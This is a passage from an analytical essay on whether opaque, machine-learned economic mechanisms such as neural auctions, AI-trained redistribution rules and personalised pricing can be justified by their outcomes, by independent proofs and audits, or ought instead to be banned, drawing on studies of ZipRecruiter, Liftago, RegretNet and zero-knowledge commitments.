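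People also live under plenty of rules they don't understand. Few taxpayers could work out their own bill from the statute, and few passengers know how an airline sets its fares. Rejecting a better rule also harms people, even if nobody can identify them. Suppose a learned procedure for allocating donated kidneys would save 20 more lives a year than one that fits on a page. A health service that chose the one-page procedure would have to justify 20 additional deaths a year for the sake of readability.

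Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) hold a cautious version of this view in *Deep mechanism design*. They think the conflict between a system's power and its transparency may be fundamental, and they ask researchers to identify the problems where greater complexity is justified. They also say that transparency gives social policies legitimacy, so they treat a good outcome as a reason to accept opacity, but not always a sufficient one.

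### A redistribution rule trained on votes

Some of the most direct evidence that people will choose a rule for its results comes from an investment game played in groups of four, described in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022). In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same number, between 2 and 10. Players could keep their coins or put them into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among them.

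Suppose the richer player has 10 coins and puts in 5, and the others have 2 each and put in everything. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. If everyone gets an equal share, each receives 4.4. If payouts are proportional to contributions, the richer player gets 8 and the others 3.2 each. A third rule, which Koster and colleagues call "liberal egalitarian", pays players according to the *fraction* of their coins they put in, so the richer player gets 2.5 and the others 5 each. Equal shares reward people who contribute nothing, and proportional payouts preserve the initial inequality. The third rule gives the richer player little reason to contribute, since that player ends this round with 7.5 coins but would have had 10 by keeping everything.

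The researchers looked for a more popular rule in four steps:

1. They recorded people playing the game, and trained neural networks to imitate how those people played and voted.
2. Another network learned by trial and error to divide the fund in whatever way won the most votes from these imitations.
3. New groups of people played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, then voted on which to use in a final paid block.
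4. The researchers added the new data to the training set and repeated the process.

The learned rule won a majority against every rival:

| Rival | Votes for the learned rule |
| --- | --- |
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| Proportional to contribution | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on simulated players who only maximised their own return | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 63.3% |

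The margin over the liberal egalitarian rule was small, and it disappeared when the starting positions were most unequal (47.4%, not reliably different from a tie). The human referees were former players who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won.

Nobody told the players how either rule worked. They knew the rules only as referees "A" and "B" and had to learn about them from the payouts. So they chose a rule for its results, as a defender of opaque rules would expect.

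But the rule's designers could understand it. Koster and colleagues gave the network no memory, so its decisions depended only on the current round, and they could draw the whole rule as a coloured surface. It broadly followed the liberal egalitarian principle but paid almost nothing to players who put in less than about half their coins. The researchers could have explained this to the players in one sentence. The experiment shows that people will vote for a rule nobody has explained to them, but it does not show whether a rule that nobody *can* explain would have done better. Human referees could take earlier rounds into account and still lost, which suggests that the restriction on memory did not do much harm here.

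Koster and colleagues reject "AI government". They describe their method as a way to develop proposals, with elected people deciding what to implement. They also warn that training on majority votes can favour the many at the expense of the few.

Later work has relied less on the researchers' own ideas. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a version that starts from a random rule, has people vote between two variants, trains on the votes and repeats. After about seven cycles, the resulting rule was more popular than strong rules that people had designed. They also describe a less encouraging case, the "AI Economist", which learned tax policy in a simulated economy, where a rule can score well and still be bad for real people. The system set rates above 50% at every income level and up to 80% for people on lower incomes, and an early test with human volunteers was inconclusive.

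*Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) describes an even less legible mechanism. Its planner infers traits that participants have not revealed and adjusts their incentives to raise total welfare. To predict what such a rule would do, a participant would need to know what the planner had inferred about them. But according to Tacchetti and colleagues, research on mechanisms of this general kind was still largely at the proof-of-concept stage as of 2025.

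### Who gains from personalised prices

Most of the evidence from real markets is about personalised pricing, where a seller uses data about an individual to set that individual's price. The welfare measure in these studies is consumer surplus, the difference between what a purchase is worth to buyers and what they pay.

*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) describes a pricing experiment with ZipRecruiter, an online recruiting service that charged small employers $99 a month. In September 2015 the company quoted randomly chosen prices to new customers. Dubé and Misra then trained a model to predict a customer's price sensitivity from its answers at registration, such as its location, the type of job and the benefits it offered. The model's best single price for all customers was $327. When prices could vary by customer, they ranged from $126 to $6,292, with a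 median of $277.

A second experiment that autumn randomly assigned new customers a price of $99, a price of $249, or a personalised price that ZipRecruiter capped at $499. Average revenue per prospective customer was $22.57, $37.79 and $41.59 respectively. Most of the gain over $99 came from raising the uniform price to $249. Personalisation increased revenue by about another 10%, though the evidence for that increase is weaker (p = 0.069).

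Dubé and Misra mainly compare uncapped personalised prices with a uniform price of $327. They estimate that personalisation reduces total consumer surplus by 25%, a loss larger than the seller's gain. Yet 63% of customers would pay less than $327. Smaller firms with part-time staff tend to gain, while larger firms with full-time staff and generous benefits tend to lose. Someone who cares enough about the worst-off buyers could reasonably prefer the personalised prices. The $499 cap cuts the loss of consumer surplus to 2% and still leaves the seller with 8% more revenue than at $327.

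But ZipRecruiter's customers had been paying $99, and every price the model recommended in the first experiment was higher, so none of them gains relative to the old price. Dubé and Misra justify their baseline, the profit-maximising uniform price, by arguing that a maturing company would be expected to charge it anyway. That may be right, but ZipRecruiter settled on $249, and the capped personalised prices lower consumer surplus by 11% compared with that price.

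Public debate about personalised pricing often omits these details. CCIA, a technology industry association with an interest in the issue, compares it to offering discounts to price-sensitive shoppers, who are often poorer. A critic in The Sling, an outlet on competition policy, replies that companies use personalised prices to charge buyers everything they are willing to pay, so only companies benefit. The ZipRecruiter results don't fit either account well. Even with all the registration data, the model captured only about 30% of the profit that a seller with perfect knowledge could extract, so many buyers still paid much less than they were willing to pay. But a discount from $327 is of little use to a customer who would otherwise have paid $99.

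Restricting the seller's data doesn't reliably help buyers either. Dubé and Misra simulated 62 combinations of the registration data, and all of them left buyers with less in total than the uniform price of $327 did. Some of the restricted combinations were worse for buyers than using all the data.

Buchholz, Doval and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time*, studied Liftago, a ride-hailing platform in Prague where drivers bid for each trip. Riders see several offers, each with a price and a waiting time, and pick one, and the platform takes 10%. Using 1.9 million ride requests, the researchers estimated how much each rider cared about money and time. They then simulated what would happen if the platform set the prices itself. These are their estimates for the most common evening route, in millions of dollars:

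| | Existing auction | Platform pricing, not personalised | Personalised pricing | Pricing by waiting time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Riders' surplus | 1.109 | 0.739 | 0.722 | 0.751 |
| Drivers' profit | 1.093 | 0.259 | 0.293 | 0.249 |
| Platform's profit | 0.417 | 1.171 | 1.262 | 1.179 |
| Total welfare | 2.619 | 2.168 | 2.277 | 2.179 |

The case for personalised pricing rests on the difference between the second and third columns. Total welfare rises by 5%, drivers earn 13% more, and riders as a group lose only 2%. Individually, 62.5% of riders gain. Those most sensitive to price and time gain a great deal, while those least sensitive to both lose half their surplus.

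The first column is much less favourable. Compared with the existing auction, personalised pricing reduces riders' surplus by 35%, drivers' profit by 73% and total welfare by 13%, while the platform's profit triples. The auction, which was best for everyone except the platform, is also probably the most legible of the four arrangements for riders, who see the competing offers and choose among them. Buchholz and colleagues suggest that the platform may have kept its charges low to build market share. If so, the auction at a 10% fee might not last, and the comparison with platform pricing would matter more.

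Pricing by waiting time is a middle option in which the platform charges more for faster rides but doesn't use anyone's history. Riders can understand this without help, and they do slightly better under it than under either of the other forms of platform pricing. However, it gives the platform less than a tenth of the extra profit that full personalisation does, so a company that is free to personalise prices fully has little reason to choose it.

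### Rules that work better when people can't see them

So far opacity has been a side effect of complexity. In other cases, designers have a reason to want it.

The most common reason is gaming, which *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* lists among the main objections to full transparency, along with privacy and the loss of a company's competitive edge. If people know exactly what a rule rewards, they may fake it. Dubé and Misra rely partly on this to explain why ZipRecruiter's customers would keep answering its questions truthfully. The company doesn't post its prices publicly, and a customer could not work out which answers lead to a low price because the algorithm uses 133 features. (Lying would also lead to worse job candidates, which would be a deterrent even if the rule were public.)

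The strength of this argument depends heavily on who loses money when people game the rule. If a tax authority hides what triggers an audit, evaders find it harder to escape, and honest taxpayers have less lost revenue to make up. At ZipRecruiter, secrecy mainly protects the seller's revenue. In the repeated auction with a learned reserve, a bidder who "games" the rule by underbidding is only trying to stop the seller from using the bidder's past honest bids against it.

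The argument also justifies less secrecy than designers might like. It gives no reason to hide a strategy-proof rule, or the weight a rule places on something people cannot change or fake. Where people can game a rule, secrecy may only slow them down. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that learned mechanisms come with no guarantee against strategic participants, and that people who know a system is learning from them may try to influence the rule it learns. If only a few participants work out a secret rule, they gain an advantage over the others, as some Boston parents did.

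In economic theory, *The Design of Ambiguous Mechanisms* (Di Tillio, Kos and Messner, 2012) shows that a seller can sometimes earn more by committing to a rule without telling the buyer exactly what it is. The result concerns buyers who are "ambiguity averse", meaning that when they don't know the odds, they judge each choice by the worst that could happen.

A small example shows how this can work. A seller has ten customers for something that costs nothing to copy. Four customers value it at 4, two at 8, and four at 10. The best single price is 8, which brings in 48 from six customers and leaves the four keenest with a gain of 2 each. Now suppose the seller asks customers what the item is worth to them and commits in advance to one of two rules:

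- Under rule A, customers who say 8 or 10 get the item at that price, and those who say 4 get nothing.
- Under rule B, customers who say 4 or 10 get the item at that price, and those who say 8 get nothing.

The customers know both rules but not which one applies. A customer who values the item at 10 might like to say 4, but would get nothing under rule A, and saying 8 would get nothing under rule B. A customer who judges each lie by its worst case therefore gains nothing from either, and may as well be honest and pay 10. A tiny discount for saying 10 would break the tie. The seller earns 56 under either rule, and the extra 8 is what the keenest customers used to keep.

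If the seller revealed that rule A applied, those customers would say 8 and get their money back. Disclosure would help them, which is why the seller won't want to disclose. The 2012 version of the paper shows that when the possible values form a continuous range, the best ambiguous mechanism takes the buyer's entire gain. The version that di Tillio and colleagues published in 2017 adds a class of such mechanisms that are easy to implement.

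It is unclear how well this would work in practice. A customer who thought the two rules equally likely would say 4 and expect to gain 3 on average. Customers who compared their experiences would soon discover the rule. *Benefits and Challenges of Ambiguous Product Information* (Lang and Wasser, 2026) cites several experiments in which people responded to ambiguous information as the theory predicts, but also one in which they reacted to it only when it was beneficial.

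Ambiguity can also serve better ends. Bose and Renou (2011), in *Mechanism Design With Ambiguous Communication Devices*, construct a case in which no clear rule can reach the efficient outcome. A participant who is honest gets 2 or 1, depending on the other person, and one who lies gets 3 or 0. The higher payoff in each case has a probability of 2/3, so lying is worth 2 on average and honesty only 5/3. The designer then sends each participant a deliberately ambiguous message, and they no longer know what odds to assign. Judging by the worst case, they now prefer honesty, which guarantees at least 1, to lying, which could give them 0.

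Here the designer uses ambiguity to achieve efficiency, not to take people's money. But Bose and Renou point out that the method exploits an inconsistency, since a person who tells the truth after receiving the message would have preferred, before it arrived, to commit to lying. A designer who relies on this gets people to act against their own earlier plan, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the mechanism simply serves them better. Bose and Renou also show that a monopolist can use the technique to capture a buyer's whole surplus.

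Lang and Wasser's model has clearer benefits for buyers. If ambiguous information about a product makes a buyer pessimistic, the seller may have to cut the price, which can leave the buyer better off. But some kinds of ambiguity in their model leave both sides worse off, and the ambiguity is about the product's value to the buyer, not the rule that sets the price. Their result therefore gives a seller little justification for keeping a pricing rule secret.

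### The charge of a double standard

Another defence of opaque systems is that critics expect more of machines than of people. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that human decisions are often far from transparent, and worry that automated ones have to meet an unrealistic standard. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets the argument out like this:

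1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If so, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.
3. Therefore, that concern is mistaken.

Young (2022) reports on psychological research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who argue that we ask algorithms for explanations partly because we wrongly believe we understand how humans decide. Judges, recruiters and doctors don't have to explain every decision they make.

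Hill disputes the inference from the first premise, arguing that AI can be opaque in a very different way from humans. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend the double standard directly. They argue that we should require more transparency from algorithms than from people in two kinds of situation.

It is reasonable to ask for more transparency from automated mechanisms than from human decision-makers, for two reasons. First, a learned pricing rule can repeat an error in millions of sales before anyone notices, while an auctioneer who misjudges a reserve price affects one sale. Second, software is often easier to examine. An engineer can change one input to a pricing model and rerun it in seconds, which is impossible with a judge's decision.

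The comparison with human judgment also has limited relevance here, because the usual alternative to a learned mechanism is a written rule. A second-price auction with an announced reserve price, for example, is easier to understand than either a neural network or an auctioneer's instincts. The double-standard argument is strongest where the alternative is human discretion, as with the referees in the investment game. The players had no more access to a human referee's reasons than to the network's, and they preferred the network.

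The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives a different warning in *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022), that transparency can undermine the expertise people wanted in the first place. Experts often act for reasons that outsiders can't follow. If they must justify themselves to the public, they may invent simpler reasons, a danger that Onora O'Neill had already described. Nguyen thinks they may also do something worse, which is to stop acting on their best reasons and do only what they can easily justify. A charity that has to report low overheads, for example, may cut back on the skilled staff who made it effective. Transparency also helps to expose bias and corruption, and Nguyen doesn't conclude that institutions should abandon it.

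If every rule in a mechanism has to fit on a page, designers may leave out considerations that matter, such as a patient's unusual medical history. How much this worsens outcomes varies between markets, and in some auctions simple rules lose only a small part of the revenue. Explaining a rule's incentives also sometimes leads people to make worse choices.

But Nguyen's argument applies to people who exercise judgment in good faith on behalf of others. It applies much less to a seller maximising revenue, whose reasons are easy to understand. It also fits learned mechanisms awkwardly, because they are already trained to optimise whatever their designers could measure. RegretNet was trained on revenue and regret, and the investment game's rule was trained on votes. If simple public measures crowd out subtler values, training a system on a simple measure can do so too, even if the resulting rule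 is too complicated for anyone to read.

### Can participants tell that the outcomes are good?

Results can justify an opaque rule only if somebody knows what they are. The players in the investment game were unusually well placed to judge the results, so they could make an informed choice without knowing the formula. After each round they saw what everyone had contributed and received, and how the referee had changed the division from equal shares. They also tried two rules in a row under the same conditions, and their votes affected which one they got.

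An employer that gets a quote of $277 from ZipRecruiter has almost none of this information. It sees one price and has no way of knowing that the best uniform price would have been $327, or that the company charged everyone $99 until recently. It can decide whether the service is worth $277, but that doesn't tell it whether the pricing rule is good for it. Some buyers might accept the quote and be satisfied with a rule that charges them $178 a month more than the old price.

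Competition reduces this problem when people can compare offers, as Liftago's riders can. If the platform replaced the auction with its own prices, riders would still see a fare but not what drivers would have accepted for the trip. They might notice that fares had risen, which they did by about 6% on average in the simulations. They would find it much harder to learn that drivers were earning about a quarter as much as before from the same rides.

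A defender can reply that someone else could make the comparison for participants. A company could keep a random group of customers on the old rule, as ZipRecruiter did during its experiment, and let an outsider publish the difference between the groups. That would be better evidence than most people's impressions, and nobody would need to understand the algorithm. But someone other than the seller would still have to choose the baseline, because a customer charged $277 is $50 better off if the baseline is $327 but $178 worse off if it is $99.

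## The view that independent checking can replace understanding

Some people think that participants in a mechanism need good reason to trust the rule, and that a proof, an audit or an agent acting for them may supply it better than an explanation would. They see participants as being in much the same position as people who take aspirin or travel by air. People took aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, and most people who take it today still don't know. Airline passengers rely on other people's tests of the flight software without having read it, and few would feel safer with a copy of the code.

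On this view, an opaque rule is acceptable only if someone has confirmed that it produces good results, but that person doesn't have to be a participant. A bidder might worry that the rule rewards lying, so that honest bidders lose out to cunning ones, or that the seller won't follow the rule. Researchers have worked on both problems, and their methods differ considerably in what they can guarantee.

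### Proving that lying doesn't pay

RegretNet's designers estimated regret by searching for profitable lies, and a search can miss some. Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, replaced the search with a calculation that finds the best possible lie. It relies on a simple fact about many neural networks: each node adds up its inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. Once you know which nodes are on and which are off, the network is just a set of linear equations. The calculation has four steps:

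1. Fix one bidder's true values, and assume that the rivals bid honestly.
2. Write an equation for each node, with a yes-or-no variable for whether the node is on.
3. Have a solver find the bid that gives the bidder the highest utility. The solver discards whole groups of on-off patterns that cannot contain a better answer, and stops when it has proved that none remains.
4. Subtract the utility of bidding honestly. What is left is the bidder's regret.

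With two bidders and two items, one network had an average regret of 0.008 by the usual search and 0.013 by the exact calculation. Across all the networks in the main tests, the search found between 53% and 84% of the true regret. Most violations were small, given that a bidder could gain at most 2 in these auctions, but the regret was about 0.1 for a few sets of values.

The method has two serious limits. It slows down quickly as items are added. In one version, a calculation took a few seconds with two items and 161 seconds with three. It also covers only one set of values at a time, so an auditor who wants to vouch for the whole rule has to test a sample and hope it includes the bad cases.

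For larger auctions, auditors still depend on searching, and some searches have been very poor. You, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret*, rechecked RegretNet and three later designs of the same general kind. Instead of starting from random lies, they first found the best lie about each item separately and then searched from combinations of those. These are their results for three bidders and ten items (CITransNet's bidders had a different distribution of values):

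| Network | Regret from the original search | Regret from the stronger search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RegretNet | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| ALGnet | 0.0016 | 0.0047 |
| CITransNet | 0.0002 | 0.0048 |
| RegretFormer | 0.0052 | 0.3658 |

RegretNet's figure held up, but RegretFormer's was about 70 times too low. The ten items are worth at most 7.5 in total, on average, even if each goes to the bidder who values it most. RegretFormer collected 6.18 of this, leaving honest bidders with no more than 0.44 each. A lie that gains 0.37 would therefore raise a bidder's profit by over 80%. A seller who trusted the original figure could have advertised this auction in good faith as almost strategy-proof.

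Researchers can now do much better for auctions of a single item. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026) uses the economist Roger Myerson's classic result that such an auction is strategy-proof if raising a winning bid never turns it into a losing one and the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. For every possible combination of rival bids, the solver looks for a bid that wins and a higher bid by the same bidder that loses. If it finds no such pair, the proof covers the whole rule.

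If a bidder could lose by bidding more when a lower bid would have won, the researchers can train the network further on that case or repair the price. Suppose a bidder would win with a bid of 6, lose with 7, and win again with anything above 7.5. The repair sets the price at 7.5 and treats all lower bids, including 6, as losing.

This certainty cost very little revenue. In tests with two bidders, average revenue was within 0.26% of an upper limit on what any such auction could earn. RegretNet did worse once Guo and colleagues had forced it to be exactly strategy-proof. It fell 2.7% short of that limit with two bidders, and with five it earned slightly less than an ordinary second-price auction with a well-chosen reserve. Guo and colleagues conclude that violations of strategy-proofness had inflated the original RegretNet's revenue.

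But their method needs very small networks and handles only one item, or several identical items if each bidder wants just one. *GemNet*'s menus are an alternative that is strategy-proof with several different items, but a designer has to build them in from the start. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) still describes the tools for verifying a network after training as working only in restricted settings.

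Certificates also go out of date when a company retrains its network. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) gives a sensible way to limit how often an auditor must check again. Suppose the auditor establishes that no lie gains more than 0.01, and the company advertises a limit of 0.02. Each small update can raise the possible gain by only part of the difference, so the auditor needs to check again only when the updates together could have raised it to 0.02. The number of checks then depends on how much the rule changes in total, not on how many updates the company makes.

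### Catching a seller who breaks the rules

A certified rule is no help if the seller ignores it. Akbarpour and Li call an auction "credible" if the seller has no profitable way to cheat undetected. The trade-off they proved for revenue-optimal auctions leaves the first-price auction as the only credible one with sealed bids, and the ascending auction as the only credible one that is strategy-proof. (They assume that bidders' values are independent and come from the same distribution.)

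The first-price auction qualifies because winners can check the price themselves. The ascending auction also qualifies, though less obviously. The seller can invent rival bidders to push up the price, but must do so without knowing how high the real bidder will go.

In the textbook case, values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the reserve is 1/2. If the last real rival drops out at 0.6 and the seller stops there, it earns 0.6. If the seller instead pretends that someone is still bidding and pushes the price to 0.7, the remaining bidder stays in with probability 3/4, so the seller expects to earn only 0.525. Nobody has to audit this seller, because cheating loses money on average wherever above the reserve the last rival drops out.

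These results depend on what the seller knows and can do. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* finds that when sellers have private information about their own costs, even the revenue-optimal first-price auction is not credible, although the ascending auction still is. It concludes that public institutions have an important role. In an online market, for example, an exchange can remove one of the seller's opportunities to cheat by publishing reserve prices before bidding starts.

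Cryptography can also help where an ascending auction would be too slow. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) builds on a two-round design in which bidders first lock in bids that nobody can read, then reveal them. A seller who wants to plant a fake bid has to choose it before seeing the real ones. For certain distributions of bidders' values, and provided nobody can break the cryptography, the resulting sealed-bid auction is strategy-proof, credible and optimal for revenue. According to *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026), an extension to several winners works only when the restrictions on who can win together have a fairly simple mathematical structure.

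Participants can also check the outcome by pooling their information. The economists Aram Grigoryan and Markus Möller have studied how many would need to do so to be sure of catching any departure from the rules. In a first-price auction, two are always enough. If the wrong person won, the winner and a loser who bid more can prove it by showing each other their bids. In a second-price auction, it can take every bidder. A winner who bid 10 and had to pay 9 cannot rule out that some bidder outside the group bid 9.

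They find the same contrast between Boston's old and new school assignment rules. Under the old rule, two families could compare their forms and see whether one child had wrongly lost a place to another who had ranked the school lower, or who had ranked it the same but had lower priority.

Under deferred acceptance, families sometimes can't detect an error by comparing their own results. Suppose Ana has a place at school B but prefers A, and Ben has a place at A but prefers B. Both would gain by swapping, which looks like a mistake. But Ana may have first held a place at A, and Ben at B, until a third child applied to A and displaced Ana. Ana then displaced Ben at B, and Ben, who has the highest priority at A, displaced the third child there. To find out whether this third child exists, Ana and Ben may need to see everyone's rankings. Boston's reform made it safe for families to rank schools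 honestly, but it also made them more dependent on an outside auditor to catch the city's errors.

### Proving things about a secret rule

An auditor who sees everything can leak it. Goethe once wanted to find out how much a publisher would pay for one of his poems, so he left a secret reserve price with his lawyer. The lawyer told the publisher, who could then offer exactly that amount. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023) retell this story in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* and show how to replace the lawyer with zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

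Here is how their method would work in the second-price auction with a secret reserve of 8 and bids of 10 and 4:

1. Everyone learns two large random numbers, g and h.
2. The seller writes 8 in binary, as 1000. For each digit, it picks a secret random exponent. It publishes g raised to that exponent if the digit is 0, and h raised to it if the digit is 1. The calculation keeps only the remainder after division by a huge prime number, so the results look random and reveal nothing about the digits.
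3. The bidders submit their bids.
4. Because 8 lies between the two bids, the seller announces the reserve and reveals the exponents. The winner's software repeats the calculation and confirms that it gives the published numbers.

To change a digit after seeing the bids, the seller would have to find an exponent that turns g into a number it had made from h. That requires solving the "discrete logarithm" problem, which experts consider infeasible on ordinary computers. (A powerful enough quantum computer could solve it, so if one were built, the method would need a different hard problem.) The winner can therefore be confident that the seller fixed the reserve of 8 in advance. With an ordinary secret reserve, the winner would have no way to know this.

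If the reserve had been 12, there would have been no sale, and the seller could have proved this was correct without revealing the 12. In binary, 12 is 1100 and 11 is 1011. A number is at least 11 if, wherever 11 has a 1, the number either has a 1 too or has a 1 further to the left where 11 has a 0. The seller would prove that its hidden digits meet this condition, without showing which digits do so. The bidders would learn only that the reserve was above 10.

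Canetti and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a designer can commit to any mechanism in this way and prove any of its properties for which the designer has a reasonably short formal proof. The calculations in their simple examples could run on a smartwatch. Participants would see something like the padlock in a web browser and rely on independent experts to examine the software.

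Requiring a formal proof excludes many learned mechanisms, although the small networks that Guo and colleagues verified would qualify. RegretNet's designers have an estimate of its regret, and cryptography cannot turn an estimate into a proof. A proof about how the seller treated the bids also doesn't show that real bidders made them.

Critics of secrecy probably worry most about how much the method can hide. Canetti and colleagues note that a designer might want to conceal whether a mechanism is designed to maximise welfare or revenue. A bidder could then have proof that bidding honestly is the best strategy without knowing whose interests the rule serves. A firm could also prove to a worker that a contract makes effort worthwhile without revealing what share of revenue it pays, and Canetti and colleagues mention that this would stop workers from comparing terms. Such secrecy would clearly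 violate Rawls's publicity condition.

They also acknowledge two further limits. If someone can state a law precisely enough, a company could prove to a regulator that its rule obeys the letter of that law, but not that it respects the spirit. And a participant who knows that two rival offers are both strategy-proof and better than nothing can't tell from that alone which to accept.

### Looking inside a trained auction

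When nobody can prove much about a network, an auditor can try to work out what its parts do. *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a version of CITransNet for two bidders and five items.

At one layer, the network represents each pairing of a bidder and an item with 64 numbers. The researchers trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express these as combinations of 512 "features", with at most 32 active at once. When they ran the auction with the reconstructed numbers, payments changed by only 0.0005 on average.

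A language model then wrote a short description of when each feature was active. A separate session of the same model used the descriptions to predict whether each feature would be active in new auctions. The feature was active in about half of them. Of the cases the model predicted to be active, 63% were (precision 0.630), and it caught 67% of the active cases (recall 0.672). These figures imply that it was right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the descriptions shuffled between features, it did no better than chance.

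The descriptions varied widely in accuracy, which the averages do not show. The description of feature 33, which mentioned "revenue-rich auctions", identified 15 of 25 active cases with no false alarms. The description of feature 1 led to 33 wrong predictions out of 50.

The researchers also tested what the features do by switching each one off, halving it and doubling it. For 165 of the 512, the outcome associated with the feature, such as revenue or the share of value that a bidder pays, moved steadily in the expected direction. They then searched for profitable lies at each setting. Turning up 26 of the 165 features raised regret by a statistically significant amount, and turning up 17 lowered it. Doubling one feature linked to bidders' utility raised average regret by 0.033.

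If a retrained network relies more heavily on features that raise regret, the auditor knows where to start looking for profitable lies. The audit can also help diagnose odd results. In one auction where almost nothing sold, the most active features suggested that the main problem was the lack of trade, even though the network was taking nearly all of the tiny value that was traded.

In a separate network for a single item, one feature was very good at distinguishing cases where the seller should keep the item, under Myerson's theory, from cases where it should sell. The network seems to have learned something that works like a reserve price, although none of its weights is one.

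I don't think an auditor should certify an auction on this evidence. Scaling a feature creates a modified auction, so the results don't directly measure how the original one treats bidders. The regret figures come from a search with three rounds of 20 starting points, fewer than the 100 that You and colleagues found inadequate for CITransNet. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that a search can only give a lower limit on regret. The method also requires full access to the network, which few outsiders have.

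A bidder learns even less, because the audit doesn't predict the price of a particular item or recommend a bid. A bidder also has to decide before there is an outcome, whereas the language model had access to the whole auction, including how the outcome compared with others, and still got about a third of its predictions wrong.

### Could a participant's own AI agent read the rule?

An AI agent working for the participant might make the problem easier. If the rule is an ordinary computer program, a current model can read it, explain it and try out different bids. This would make rules written by language models much more accessible to people who can't read code.

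The agent wouldn't need to understand a neural network's rule to use it. For five bidders and ten items, a search by You et al. took 1.19 hours to cover 10,000 sets of values, or less than half a second each. An agent with a copy of the network could look for a better bid than the honest one about as fast. But the search assumes that the rivals' bids are known. In a real auction, the agent would have to guess them, and its guesses would be worse if the rivals had agents doing the same thing.

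*When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* notes that when AI agents play on behalf of participants, any guarantee about incentives is approximate and applies only to the particular set of agents tested. If many bidders switch to a new model, the guarantee may no longer hold.

Agents can also serve their users badly. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft Research had AI agents shop for simulated customers and found that every model it tested strongly favoured the first offer it received. Newer models may not do this, but an ordinary user would find it hard to tell. So the agent needs checking too, especially if it comes from a company that also sells things.

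An agent cannot read a rule that the seller keeps secret, but it can verify a proof about the rule. Checking a proof is also more reliable than interpreting a network, because software can do it mechanically. When a rule rewards strategy, reading it helps some participants at the expense of others. Bidders with better agents would have the kind of advantage that well-informed parents had in Boston. Under a strategy-proof rule, a cheap agent that reports its user's preferences does as well as an expensive one.

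### Who checks, and what they check for

The comparison with medicines and aircraft depends on who does the testing. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

Experimental evidence also suggests that it matters who pays the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In a two-year trial, the researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Reports on those factories became more accurate, and the factories polluted less.

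Formal proofs are less vulnerable to this problem because anyone with the right software can recheck them, whoever paid for them. Audits like Kong and colleagues' are more vulnerable because they involve many judgments about what to measure and how hard to search. These audits also need the company's cooperation, unless a court orders access, as with the technical committee for Google, or participants pool their own records, as Uber drivers have done.

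Even an honest auditor can check only the properties on the list. The methods here mostly test whether honest bidding is best, whether honest bidders ever pay more than an item is worth to them, and whether the seller followed the rule. Economists have good reasons to care about these properties, but participants might choose others, such as whether they pay more than their neighbours. Boston's assignment procedure would have passed a test of strategy-proofness throughout the years when its walk-zone compromise had almost no effect.

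The period a certificate covers also matters. When each week's reserve price depends on the previous week's bids, an auditor who checked every auction separately would find zero regret but miss what a bidder can gain by underbidding early.

A rule can also pass all of these tests and leave the participant with almost no gain. Suppose the seller has enough data about the first bidder to predict that it values the item at about 10. Before the auction, the seller commits to a reserve of 9.90 for that bidder. Bidding honestly is still the bidder's best strategy, it pays less than the item is worth to it, and the seller can prove that it fixed the reserve in advance. The bidder gains 0.10, the same as if the seller had opened the bids and cheated.

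Auditors could test for this too. A regulator might require that a reserve not depend on data about the individual bidder, or that bidders keep at least a fifth of the value on average. Both requirements are precise enough to check. But somebody has to decide that bidders are entitled to a fifth, and an auditor's technical skill doesn't help with that decision. An auditor told only to confirm strategy-proofness would have no reason to mention the 9.90.

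## The view that exploitative rules should be banned rather than explained

A seller that sets a reserve of 9.90 for a bidder who values the item at 10 could fully explain what data it holds, what it predicted, and how it made that prediction. The bidder would still have to pay 9.90 or go without. Some people conclude that explanation is the wrong remedy for such a rule, and want the law to limit what a rule may do to people, however clearly a company describes it.

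The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives a harsher example in its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026). A ride-hailing company charges a passenger more for a trip to a medical facility because its data suggest a life-threatening emergency. If the app displayed this reason in large type, the passenger would understand the price and still pay it.

Disclosure helps people only if they notice it, understand it, work out what the rule costs them, find a better offer and take it. If they fail at any of these steps, the company keeps the money. The company handles the same transaction thousands of times a day and can test which notices people ignore, while the customer may be in a hurry. A ban moves most of this work to companies and regulators. EPIC (2026), a privacy nonprofit, took this position before the New York City Council, arguing that using people's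 personal information to set prices is unfair in itself.

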